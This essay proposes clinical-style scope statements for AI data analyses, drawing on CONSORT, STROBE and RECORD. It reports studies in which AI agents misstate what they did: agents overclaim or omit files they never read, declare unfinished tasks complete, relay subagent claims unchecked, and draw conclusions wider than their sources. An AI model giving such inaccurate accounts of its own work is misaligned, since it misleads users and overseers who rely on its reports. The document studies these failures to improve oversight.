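# Clinical reporting checklists as a model for disclosing the scope of AI data analyses

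## What the scope of an analysis is, and how medicine came to use reporting checklists

AI agents now analyze data and write reports on their analyses, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data the agent examined. Medicine had a similar problem with reports written by people. Since the 1990s, medical journals have asked researchers to follow reporting guidelines, which are agreed lists of the minimum a research report must contain, usually issued with a checklist. A comparable rule for AI would require every data analysis to include a scope statement, a fixed set of fields in which the agent discloses how many records it used, what period they came from, what it left out and how sound the data were.

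Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent how sales have developed over the last three years. The folder holds three files, for 2023, 2024 and 2025, with 12,000 orders each. The agent opens only the 2025 file, compares the first half of the year with the second, and writes, "Sales rose." The arithmetic is correct, but the owner will take the answer to cover all three years, having no reason to suspect that the agent never opened the other two files.

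### The four parts of scope

The scope of an analysis is the data it actually used, which may differ from the data the user had in mind. It has four parts. Sample size is the number of records used in the calculation, reported with their sources. Coverage is the share of the relevant material that the agent examined, here one file of three. Readers need it because a sample size means little without a total. The time window runs from the earliest record used to the latest, regardless of the period the user asked about. Exclusions are the records the agent had but dropped. If its code discards 700 of 12,000 orders because it cannot read their dates, the analysis rests on the remaining 11,300.

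Data quality is the part of the scope that a reader is least able to guess. If the shop's card terminal failed for two weeks in March 2025, the file would lack most of the sales from those weeks. The first half of the year would look weaker than it was, and the failure alone could account for the rise. A report that left this out could mislead the owner even if it gave the other three parts of the scope correctly.

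An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as opening files and running code. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that to turn a question in ordinary language into code, a data-analysis agent has to decide which sources to use, how much of them to use, what the columns mean and which statistical definition applies. The execution record is a log of each tool call, showing what the agent opened, ran and got back, and is kept separately from the report the agent writes. For the shop, the record would hold one command that loads the 2025 file, the row count that came back, the filter that removed 700 orders and the code for the comparison, but no command for the other two files. The owner ordinarily reads only the final report.

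### A false claim, an omission, and a conclusion wider than the data

A report misrepresents scope when it states or implies a scope other than the actual one. The plainest case is a false claim, as when an agent writes "I reviewed all three annual files" and the execution record contradicts it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call such a statement an overclaim. Comparing the statement with the execution record is enough to establish an overclaim, without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive or whether its analysis was correct.

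An omission is harder to establish as a fault. Suppose the agent writes "Sales rose by 8 per cent" and does not mention files. Nothing it wrote is false, but the owner assumes the figure covers the three years in the original question. To call this a fault, a checker needs both the log and a standard for what the agent should have disclosed, since the agent's developer can always reply that the missing detail did not matter. An agreed list of fields settles that argument in advance, because leaving out a required detail leaves a field empty. Both failures are common. In the tests that Smyth and colleagues ran on twelve models, 80.4% of the reviews that left files unread misled the reader in one of these two ways.

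The agent may also disclose its scope correctly and then draw a conclusion that goes beyond the data, as in "Using the 2025 file, I find that sales have grown steadily for three years." A scope statement does not prevent this error, but it lets the reader catch it by comparing the stated scope with the conclusion.

An agent can misstate the scope of its analysis even when it tries to use all the data. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that lost a whole year of data by combining two tables with an inner join, which keeps only the rows with a match in both. The code gave no warning, and the later steps ran without that year. This is a silent error, a wrong result from code that appears to have worked. Wrong scope or selection was the most frequent kind of silent error they found. It occurred in 17.6% of the answers from DS-STAR, an existing agent, and still in 15.6% of the answers from their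 own system, which checks operations as they run. An agent that filled in its time window from its plan would have listed the lost year as included, so an accurate entry has to come from a count taken after the join.

### How CONSORT came about

Complaints about scope in medical papers are much older than any checklist. *A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* (Altman and Simera, 2015) quotes Raymond Pearl, who complained in 1919 about "sweeping conclusions drawn from a sample so meager" that they could not be sound. Ten years later Halbert Dunn, a doctor turned statistician, reviewed 200 papers and judged that about half should not have been published as they stood, because they had too few observations or their arguments needed more statistics.

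Reviewers who wanted to judge a study's methods repeatedly found that the authors had not described them. In 1963 a reviewer named Glick looked up the length of treatment in 29 psychiatric studies. Two did not report it, and four were as vague as "at least two months". Without a clear time window, these studies were useless for comparison, however well the doctors had done the work.

Guidelines for authors that covered whole articles began in earnest in the 1990s. In December 1994 two groups independently published lists of what to include in a report of a randomised trial, a study in which chance decides which treatment each patient receives. One group had met to develop a scale for scoring the quality of trials, but early in the meeting Tom Chalmers argued that poor reporting undermined any such assessment, and the participants turned to reporting instead. Drummond Rennie, deputy editor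 of the medical journal *JAMA*, then proposed merging the two lists. Members of both groups met in Chicago in 1996 and produced CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials.

The CONSORT group revised the list in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram. The paper opens by quoting Douglas Altman, one of the founders of the movement, who wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". Several of the latest changes concern scope. Authors must now define who is included in each analysis, explain how they handled missing data, and give the number of participants behind each main result. The checklist had been in use for nearly thirty years, and the group still found gaps in what authors had to disclose about the data behind a result.

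### The participant flow diagram

The diagram is the most widely adopted part of CONSORT and the closest to a scope statement. The authors fill in boxes showing how many people they assessed for the trial, how many they randomly assigned to each treatment, and how many received that treatment, completed the follow-up and entered the final analysis. They also give the number of people who dropped out at each step and the reasons.

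The reasons matter because people rarely leave a study at random. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a patient may miss the last appointment because the illness flared up or the drug did harm. An analysis of the patients who remain will then make the drug look better than it is. The paper also asks authors to distinguish patients who were lost from those the investigators removed, for example for failing to follow the protocol, since removal is a choice and can bias the result. For the shop, the same chart would need four numbers: 36,000 orders in the folder, 12,000 loaded, 700 dropped for unreadable dates, and 11,300 analysed. The owner would see from the first two that 24,000 orders were never loaded.

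Authors do not always fill in every box. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* covers 236 reports that included a diagram. Of these, 98% gave the number of people randomised, but only 57% gave the number excluded for not meeting the entry criteria. The exclusion count matters more for judging how far the results apply to other patients than for judging whether the comparison between treatments is fair, so other omissions could be more damaging. Still, providing a space for exclusions did not by itself ensure that authors reported the number, and designers of a scope statement should expect the same problem.

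### From trials to data that nobody collected for the question

Much medical research is observational, meaning that researchers record what happens to people without deciding who gets which treatment. A workshop in Bristol in 2004 led to STROBE, a 22-item checklist for the three main observational designs: studies that follow a group over time, studies that compare people who have a disease with people who do not, and studies of a population at a single point in time. Von Elm, Altman and colleagues (2007) made the case for the checklist in *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement*. They cited a survey of stroke research in which 17 of 49 articles did not specify who had been eligible, so readers could not know which patients the findings described.

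STROBE covers observational research in general, including studies in which researchers recruit participants and collect the data themselves. A growing share of research uses data that already exist, such as insurance claims, hospital records and disease registries. Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues (2015), in *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement*, define such data as collected without a prior research question. Some STROBE items don't suit these data. For example, Wang and Pottegård (2023), in *Building transparency and reproducibility into the practice of pharmacoepidemiology and outcomes research*, point to the item on reasons for non-participation, which has little meaning when nobody was invited to take part. RECORD therefore adds 13 items to STROBE, including items on how researchers selected, cleaned and filtered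 the records.

Of the three guidelines, RECORD is the closest model for an AI analyst, because an agent also usually works on data collected for another purpose. The shop's files, for example, exist because the till logs payments. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, an evaluation of an agent on clinical data, used records of 118,255 visits that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built up over more than eleven years of treating patients. With such data, the analyst sets the scope by writing filters after the data has been collected. A trial team usually notices when it loses a patient, but an analyst can remove a hundred thousand people with one line of code and may not notice.

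Benchimol and colleagues reprint an example of good reporting from a lung cancer study that began with 161,401 people insured under Medicare, the American public scheme that mainly covers older people, and ended with a cohort of 46,544. A reader who learned only the first figure would think the study was more than three times its real size. Researchers also cannot safely copy the scope from their plan. Wang and Pottegård write that data collected for other purposes will almost always contain quirks that force changes to the plan.

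The scope of an AI analysis is easier to check than that of a medical study, because the agent's execution record already exists when the agent finishes its report, and whoever runs the agent can compare the two. A reader who doubts a flow diagram in a medical paper would need the patient data to check it, and the agreements under which researchers obtain health records generally forbid sharing them. But scope is harder to disclose in the AI case, because RECORD relies on authors knowing what they left out, and the agent that lost a year of data in a join had not detected the loss.

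### Endorsing a guideline and adhering to it

A journal endorses a reporting guideline when it recommends or requires that authors follow it. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) counted a journal as an endorser if it had published an editorial in favour of CONSORT, mentioned CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or asked for a completed checklist with the manuscript. More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by then. None of these acts requires an editor to check the article against the checklist, and Turner and colleagues could not find out how many editors did, because journals did not consistently publish their procedures.

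Adherence is the share of a guideline's items that a report fulfils, as judged by someone other than its authors. Blanco, Altman and colleagues (2019), in *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines*, instead use the word for the steps authors take to comply, and call the outcome complete reporting. They cite an overview of 50 reviews of health research that assessed adherence in the first sense. In 43 of these, the reviewers found adherence inadequate or in need of improvement.

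The distinction between endorsing a rule and following it also applies to AI agents. A company that adds "always state the sample size" to its agent's instructions has endorsed a rule, but someone still has to measure whether the agent's reports comply. An agent's statement that "this report follows the scope checklist" does not prove that the report does. *Describing the landscape of nutrition- and diet-related randomized controlled trials*, a study of trial protocols, makes the same point about human authors, since citing a guideline does not guarantee that they adhered to it.

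### What a reporting guideline leaves alone

Reporting guidelines govern what authors report, and their developers stress that the guidelines do not measure how well a study was done. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to score the quality of a trial, since it does not prescribe correct methods. In a companion paper, von Elm and colleagues took some of their examples of good reporting from studies whose results later research failed to confirm. Wang and Pottegård write that highly transparent research can be "intractably biased".

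CONSORT deliberately covers only how a trial is reported, not how good the trial was, and Altman and Simera list this among the reasons for its success. Many older tools for rating papers mixed the two, so a low score could mean a bad trial or just a badly described one. Guideline developers do hope that researchers who know they must report their exclusions will think harder about making them. But those researchers plan a study over months, while an AI agent may fill in its checklist fields only after the analysis is over.

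In the shop, an agent could report that it used one of three files, with 11,300 orders from January to December 2025, that it dropped 700 orders with unreadable dates, and that card sales are missing for two weeks in March. That would satisfy any checklist without answering the question, though the owner would know to ask for the other two files. But if the code had also counted refunds as sales, the sales figure would be wrong even if every field were accurate.

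## Controlled tests of whether AI agents report what they examined

A scope statement would help the shop owner only if the agent filled it in truthfully. The most direct evidence on whether agents do this comes from OverclaimBench, a test suite that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. They gave agents folders of files to review, logged every tool call, and compared the files each agent had opened with what it told the user.

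### Five folders and a lenient rule

In each of the five tasks, an agent writes a one-page brief on the contents of a folder. In the three code tasks, the agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews the configuration of a company's servers (100 files), or decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the two text tasks, it vets 240 mathematical proofs or turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The largest task filled 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models, and the other tasks filled 27% or less, so context limits cannot explain why these models left files unread.

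The team ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each run in its maker's own coding program. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and were run in Anthropic's program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counts as touched if a tool returned to the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. Opening the file is enough, and so is a search that returns one such line, but seeing the file's name is not. This rule is lenient, since an agent that saw one line of a long file is counted as having touched it. Even so, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. Only 19.3% of runs read every line, and of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

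A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It classified the 774 incomplete runs as admissions, in which the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything; omissions, in which it did not mention the gap; or explicit overclaims, in which it said it had read files in full when it had not touched at least one of them. Omissions and explicit overclaims both count as misleading reports. On average, they made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

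| Class of run | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Some overclaims were extreme. In one run on the proofs, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single file and told the user it had read all 240 in full. Omissions tend to look more careful. In a run on the payments service, GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show its text to the agent. By contrast, in one run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 listed how many files it had read in each folder, 74 in all, and called the unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". This is close to a completed scope statement, although the agent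 had not been given a form to fill in.

### The agents had already been asked about scope

Some agents gave misleading reports even though the prompts asked them to state how they had scoped the review, so a free-form request was not enough. Smyth and colleagues did not test a fixed form, so OverclaimBench does not show whether one would have worked better.

The classes suggest where a form could help. One agent said its review covered "every registered HTTP route", a unit it had chosen itself. A field for the number of files opened, out of the total, would rule out that answer. The agent would have to give the true number, give a false one or leave the field visibly empty. But an agent that has already claimed to have read everything could repeat the claim in the form.

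A form that turned every omission into an admission and changed nothing else would have removed 213 of the 622 misleading reports, about a third. The benefit would have depended heavily on the model, because 54 of Grok-4.6's 62 misleading reports were omissions, while all 36 of Claude Opus 5's were explicit overclaims. Asking for an exact count might also lead some agents to check before answering, in which case a form would help more than this estimate suggests.

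The wording of the reporting field matters too. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 proofs but read 57% of the lines, then told the user it had read every proof. That run counts as complete under the lenient rule. Similarly, an agent that loads a sales file but uses half of its rows could list its files accurately, so a scope statement also needs to give the number of records used.

### What the unread files cost

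Smyth and colleagues had planted 15 defects in the folders, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents that explicitly claimed to have examined more than they had missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The difference comes from what the agents read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. A false claim took away the user's reason to check again, though it did not cause the miss itself.

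Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 76.8% of defects, the highest rate of any group. This was partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where defects were hard to find. But a user who reads that admission at least knows the review is unfinished.

Agents that accessed every file still missed about a third of the defects. In a side test, the team gave a model only a defective proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. An accurate scope statement would not have exposed the error.

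### More reading did not bring more disclosure

Agents might misreport their coverage because a long review is too much work for one agent. Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing the work helps in 1,200 further runs with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The prompt required the agent to use subagents (other agents that it starts and gives part of the work) in half of the runs and forbade them in the rest. The tasks and files were the same.

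Delegation made the reviews better. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each group. But among incomplete reviews, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were above 90% in both groups. With delegation, agents in the incomplete reviews made fewer explicit overclaims and many more omissions.

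Delegation still reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183 per 600, so a user who picks a report at random is less likely to get a misleading one. The higher rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews does not prove that delegation made the agents less honest. Delegation may have helped agents complete the easiest reviews, leaving the ones they would have misreported anyway. The experiment did show that better coverage was not enough to make agents disclose the remaining gaps.

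Delegation also creates another way for the main agent to misreport scope, because it has to rely on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues cite documentation in which Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If several agents split a data analysis, each would need to return its own counts.

### How far the OverclaimBench rates carry

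The study used only five tasks, all of them demanding. The team designed them to require thorough reading, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. The team also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often AI reports mislead in general. The tests do show that current agents misreport their coverage even when they could have finished the work, were not told to deceive and had working tools.

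The agents in these tests reviewed files and did not analyse data statistically. An agent reviewing files can easily report which ones it skipped, because it either opened a file or did not, and its context contains the evidence. OverclaimBench does not measure whether agents notice and report silent errors, such as a year of data lost in a join.

The team measured coverage without AI judgement but used an AI judge to classify the agents' claims. To check the classifications, they had the judge classify all 774 incomplete runs eight times. It gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them, and most of the remaining disagreement was between omission and explicit overclaim, which does not affect the combined rate. This consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with human readers would be, because a model could misclassify the same kind of sentence all eight times.

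The same models look much better in a different test. According to a blog post by Digital Applied (2026) on the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic asked models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews were misleading. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one difference is relevant to scope. A failed test leaves an error message in the session, but an unopened file leaves nothing, so the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. Models that report visible failures accurately may therefore still fail to report what they never examined.

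### Conclusions wider than the evidence

An agent can also list its sources correctly but claim more than they support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied this in systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. The paper calls a conclusion "smoothed" if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

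Singha Roy and colleagues start by extracting the main conclusions of a report. One AI agent then searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model weighs both sets of evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. They treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

They tested seven systems on four sets of questions, and at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more for every system on every set. On the largest set, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring pattern was scope expansion, in which a report presents a result from a particular setting as a general rule. For example, one report stated that one AI model design needs far fewer parameters than its rivals. The cited papers had found that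 the design saved computation in particular comparisons, and models of this design often had at least as many parameters as the others.

Many of the agents had hardly read the documents they cited. On 65 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two-thirds of the reports, neither model opened any cited page. Luna worked mostly from search-result snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters. Readers are likely to assume that an agent read the sources it cites, so a long reference list can mislead them about scope even if every entry is relevant. Reporting the number of pages opened beside the number cited would show them the difference.

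Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the same two models the full text of the documents they had cited, an instruction to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. For Sonnet 5, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 44% with the instruction alone, to 51% with the documents alone, and to 25% with both. Luna's share fell from 29% to 12% with both, but changed little with either alone. An instruction to state limitations is of limited use to an agent that has seen only snippets, because the limitations often appear later in the document.

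The scores involve a good deal of judgement. Two people rated 73 of the conclusions by the same rules, and the first rater confirmed a score of 3 or more for only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had flagged. The exact percentages are uncertain, but disagreement of this size is very unlikely to explain the gap between 27% and 93%. The method also compares a conclusion only with the documents in the report, so it does not establish whether the conclusion is true, since other research might support it.

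### Summaries that drop the limits of a study

Summarising medical research is a simpler test, because the agent works from one text, which includes the limits of its findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models write 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as broadening a result if it dropped the number or group to which the result applied, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

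One of the original texts concluded that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. It added a claim of safety and left out the doses and the time window, although both were in the text the model was given.

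Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion of this sort. When simply asked for summaries, ChatGPT-4o included such a conclusion in 65 and LLaMA 3.3 70B in 89. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised the count for most models, including ChatGPT-4o (to 80) and DeepSeek (from 46 to 87), but lowered it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 31 to 24). Because the instruction did not list the details to preserve, these results are only weak evidence about how a form with a field for the time window would perform. They are evidence against relying on a general request to be careful.

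Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals. The newer models were tested on only 100 abstracts, so this result does not prove that the models were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised conclusions, twice as many as the originals, but the difference narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

The researchers also compared three of the models with human experts who had summarised the same medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. But the human writers were specialists addressing other specialists, and a university press office might have generalised more often than they did. The study judged summaries against the original text, so a summary in the present tense counted as broader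 than the original even where the evidence would justify it. The rates therefore measure departures from the source rather than errors about medicine.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It compares how lay people, scientists and language models interpret generics, which are statements about a whole category without a number, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure". It suggests that models may give such statements too much credit and therefore overuse them in summaries.

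The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now well over a year old. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a related problem in five models, four of them newer than those in the earlier test. The fifth, LLaMA 3.3 70B, appeared in both. They asked the models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and measured whether the new version sounded more or less certain than the original. On average, each model changed the degree of certainty in 30% to 49% of sentences, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Prompts designed to prevent this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These results show that newer models still drop qualifications when they rewrite text. They do not repeat the earlier test, because they measure certainty rather than scope, and a sentence can keep its "may" while losing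 its time window.

The Claude 4.5 model in the test made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An agent that summarises its subagents' summaries also rewrites findings several times. A number in a fixed field should be less likely to change than a qualification in a sentence, because the next agent can copy it exactly, but Belem and colleagues did not test this. The study's 129 human raters agreed little about how certain sentences were, but the AI judge matched their average opinion better than a typical rater did.

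### Complaints from real users

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether misreporting causes problems for people in ordinary work, which laboratory tasks do not show. The study used 20,574 logged sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. A model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed episodes without enough support in the conversation. Of the 16,118 that remained, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, mostly agents that declared a task finished or successful when it was not. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes and confirmed 93%.

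The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which something went wrong, not of all sessions. Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of all problems, while the number of problems per user message fell. Developers therefore did not necessarily encounter more false reports than before. Other errors, such as faulty code, may simply have declined faster.

In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction, and Tang and colleagues describe agents that reported a developer's condition as met when it visibly was not. This is a risk for any checklist that an agent completes about itself. If a developer's rule is "include the sample size after exclusions", an agent could say it has done so but give the number from before the exclusions.

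The logs contain only the failures that developers noticed and mentioned. A programmer can check a claim that a button works by pressing it, but the shop owner cannot tell from a sales figure whether the agent opened all three files or only one. Field data like these probably miss many misstatements of scope and cannot show how often such misstatements occur.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used real requests that were closer to data analysis. Users had sent them to K-Dense Web, a platform for scientific work run by the researchers' own company. Nine models carried out the requests in 1,602 runs, and three AI judges scored each run without knowing which model had produced it. Overclaiming was the judges' most frequent complaint, appearing in 31.4% of their assessments. The average score was 6.22 for scientific accuracy and 7.33 for communication, and all nine models scored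 lower on accuracy. The 31.4% is not a share of runs, and a complaint about overclaiming does not necessarily mean that the report contradicted the execution record, so the figure does not show how many reports gave the wrong sample size or time window.

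## Case studies of AI data analyses: errors that an accurate scope statement shows or hides

Checking whether an AI analysis used the right records requires knowing which records those are. Wu, Fu and colleagues knew this when they wrote *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026), because Fu had led an earlier study of the same data and released its code. They compared the agent's reports with its logs and with the earlier study. When the agent planned its own analysis, its reports mostly matched its logs, but most of the analyses covered the wrong group of eyes.

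### Seven runs that lost 184 eyes

The data describe patients at Moorfields with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. Doctors treat it with injections into the eye. Fu and colleagues (2020) stated the scope of the earlier study in one sentence of *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy*. Of 10,744 eyes treated between October 2008 and February 2020, 7,802 met the criteria, which required that an eye be previously untreated and be the first treated in that patient. The sentence does not show how many of the 2,942 excluded eyes failed each criterion.

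Wu and colleagues gave these data to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork can also choose its own programming language and strategy. They asked the agent to propose research questions, to plan and carry out an analysis of three given outcomes, or to carry out the investigators' plan. They ran each combination of mode and instructions three times, for 27 runs. Eighteen runs required an analysis, and 17 of them completed one.

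One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The earlier study had used 5,978 eyes for this outcome. In seven of the nine runs with a self-written plan, the agent used 5,794, 184 too few. Wu and colleagues traced the loss in the six Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality at a cut-off, and one Cowork run fell short by the same number. A filter such as "fewer than 70" drops records with exactly 70, which "70 or fewer" would keep, and neither version produces a warning.

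A report that gives "n = 5,794" then accurately discloses the size of the wrong cohort (the group of patients or eyes that a study analyses). Comparing the report with the log would not reveal the error, because the two agree. Running the agent again would not have revealed it either, since all six Chat and Code runs produced the same number, and a user could easily have taken that agreement for confirmation.

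The missing eyes had little effect on the results. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years whichever cohort the agent used. The main statistical result was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly eyes with better and worse starting vision reached 70 letters. In the reference analysis, five extra letters at the start multiplied the rate of reaching 70 by 1.434. The table sorts the 17 finished runs by cohort size and by whether their hazard ratio was within 1% of that value, after converting any ratios the agent gave per letter to ratios per five letters.

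| Eyes analysed | Runs | Hazard ratio within 1% | Hazard ratio further off | No hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,978 (correct) | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5,794 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,809 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In all four runs with the right cohort and the wrong hazard ratio, the agent had included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan excluded it. The errors ranged from 7% to 15%. A reader who trusted only the reports with the correct sample size would have accepted all four of these results and rejected six good ones. A correct sample size is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the analysis is sound, though there are too few runs to conclude that results with a correct sample size are less reliable.

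Wu and colleagues write that every completed run with the investigators' plan selected the reference cohort, but their table lists a different number of eyes, 5,809, for one Cowork run. The counts above follow the table, which shows the reference cohort in seven of the eight completed runs with the investigators' plan and two of the nine in which the agent wrote the plan. The investigators' plan specified who was eligible, so a precise rule probably prevented most of the boundary errors.

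### The rule and the number it removed

A more detailed exclusion field could have revealed the missing eyes. *Where to weight?* (2026), a statistics paper that uses the American health survey NHANES, has a table with the necessary detail. It starts with 5,814 participants aged 40 to 70 and removes 1,100 under a diabetes rule, listing the variable and the accepted codes. It then removes 8 for pregnancy, 34 for missing sleep data, 368 for a missing blood test and 3 for missing education, which leaves 4,301. Another analyst could apply each rule to the public data and check whether it removes the same number of participants.

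In the eye data, the count alone would not have revealed the error. The incorrect cohort of 5,794 leaves out 2,008 of the 7,802 eyes and the correct one leaves out 1,824, but neither figure looks odd. Readers would also need the exact rule the code applied, including whether it used "fewer than" or "or fewer", and ideally the number of records exactly on the cut-off. A statement that the filter removed 184 eyes exactly on the cut-off would prompt an eye specialist to ask whether they belonged in the study, though most other readers would not think to ask.

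Who counts as an expert depends on the data. If the shop's agent reported that it had kept orders "before 31 December 2025", the owner would immediately notice the missing day of trading without knowing any statistics.

Some filter errors are easier to spot. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a small firm's simulated contact database, where the query tool ignored field names it did not recognise. When an agent misnamed a field in a filter, the tool returned all 415 records and the agent carried on as if the filter had worked. A scope statement computed from the output would include the line "records removed: 0", which would show any reader that something had gone wrong.

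### A crash that the report left out

In one Chat run, the agent's plan treated starting vision as a continuous variable, but its script sorted vision into categories and crashed. The agent fixed the problem and reran the analysis, then summarized the second attempt's results without mentioning the first attempt. Wu and colleagues list this among the errors and advise checking that a summary and the script supplied with it belong to the same log.

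Omitting the rewrite matters here because the reader could receive one script and the results of another, though rewriting code after a crash is normal and nobody expects a report to list every typing error. A scope statement would not have revealed the rewrite, since both attempts could have used the same 5,794 eyes. The reader would need a record of which run produced the reported numbers.

This was an exception. Wu and colleagues compared each results summary line by line with the log, and the numbers matched in nearly all runs. When they asked the model about the earlier study in separate sessions without any files, it gave the correct published cohort size, 5,978. In the analyses, however, the agent reported the 5,794 that its code had produced and did not replace it with the published number.

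A scope statement copied accurately from a run can also repeat the run's errors. In the Cowork run with 5,809 eyes, the agent reported that better starting vision went with a shorter period of good vision, the reverse of the true relationship, and confidently explained why. The run had split the patients' histories into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference analysis. A row count in the scope statement might have alerted a statistician who knew roughly how many to expect.

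### Differences between identical groups

Kucharski (2026), in *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, tested whether an AI tool would find differences in data that contained none. He simulated 2,000 survey answers about emotions and labelled them "UK", then copied them and labelled the copies "US". When he gave the shuffled file of 4,000 answers to Microsoft Copilot on its default setting, it described how the two countries differed in tone, intensity and style.

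In a second test, Kucharski repeated the same 200 statements about careers under five country names. Copilot's keyword counts were identical for every country. It still produced percentages in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts, and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French.

A basic scope statement for the first report would have listed 4,000 answers, 2,000 from each country, with none excluded. These entries would describe the file correctly but make the report look better than it was, because Copilot's account of the two countries cannot have come from comparing the answers. The statement would reveal this only if it recorded which data went into each conclusion, and Copilot does not show its working in enough detail for a user to record that.

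A check for repeated answers would have exposed the problem more simply. Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, gave the same files to Claude Opus 4.6 with neutral labels such as "Country 1". Claude ran code and reported that the first file held only 400 distinct statements, each appearing equally often in both countries. A reader who saw that result in a data-quality field would dismiss a claim that the countries differed. Copilot again described differences and assigned real flags to the unnamed countries.

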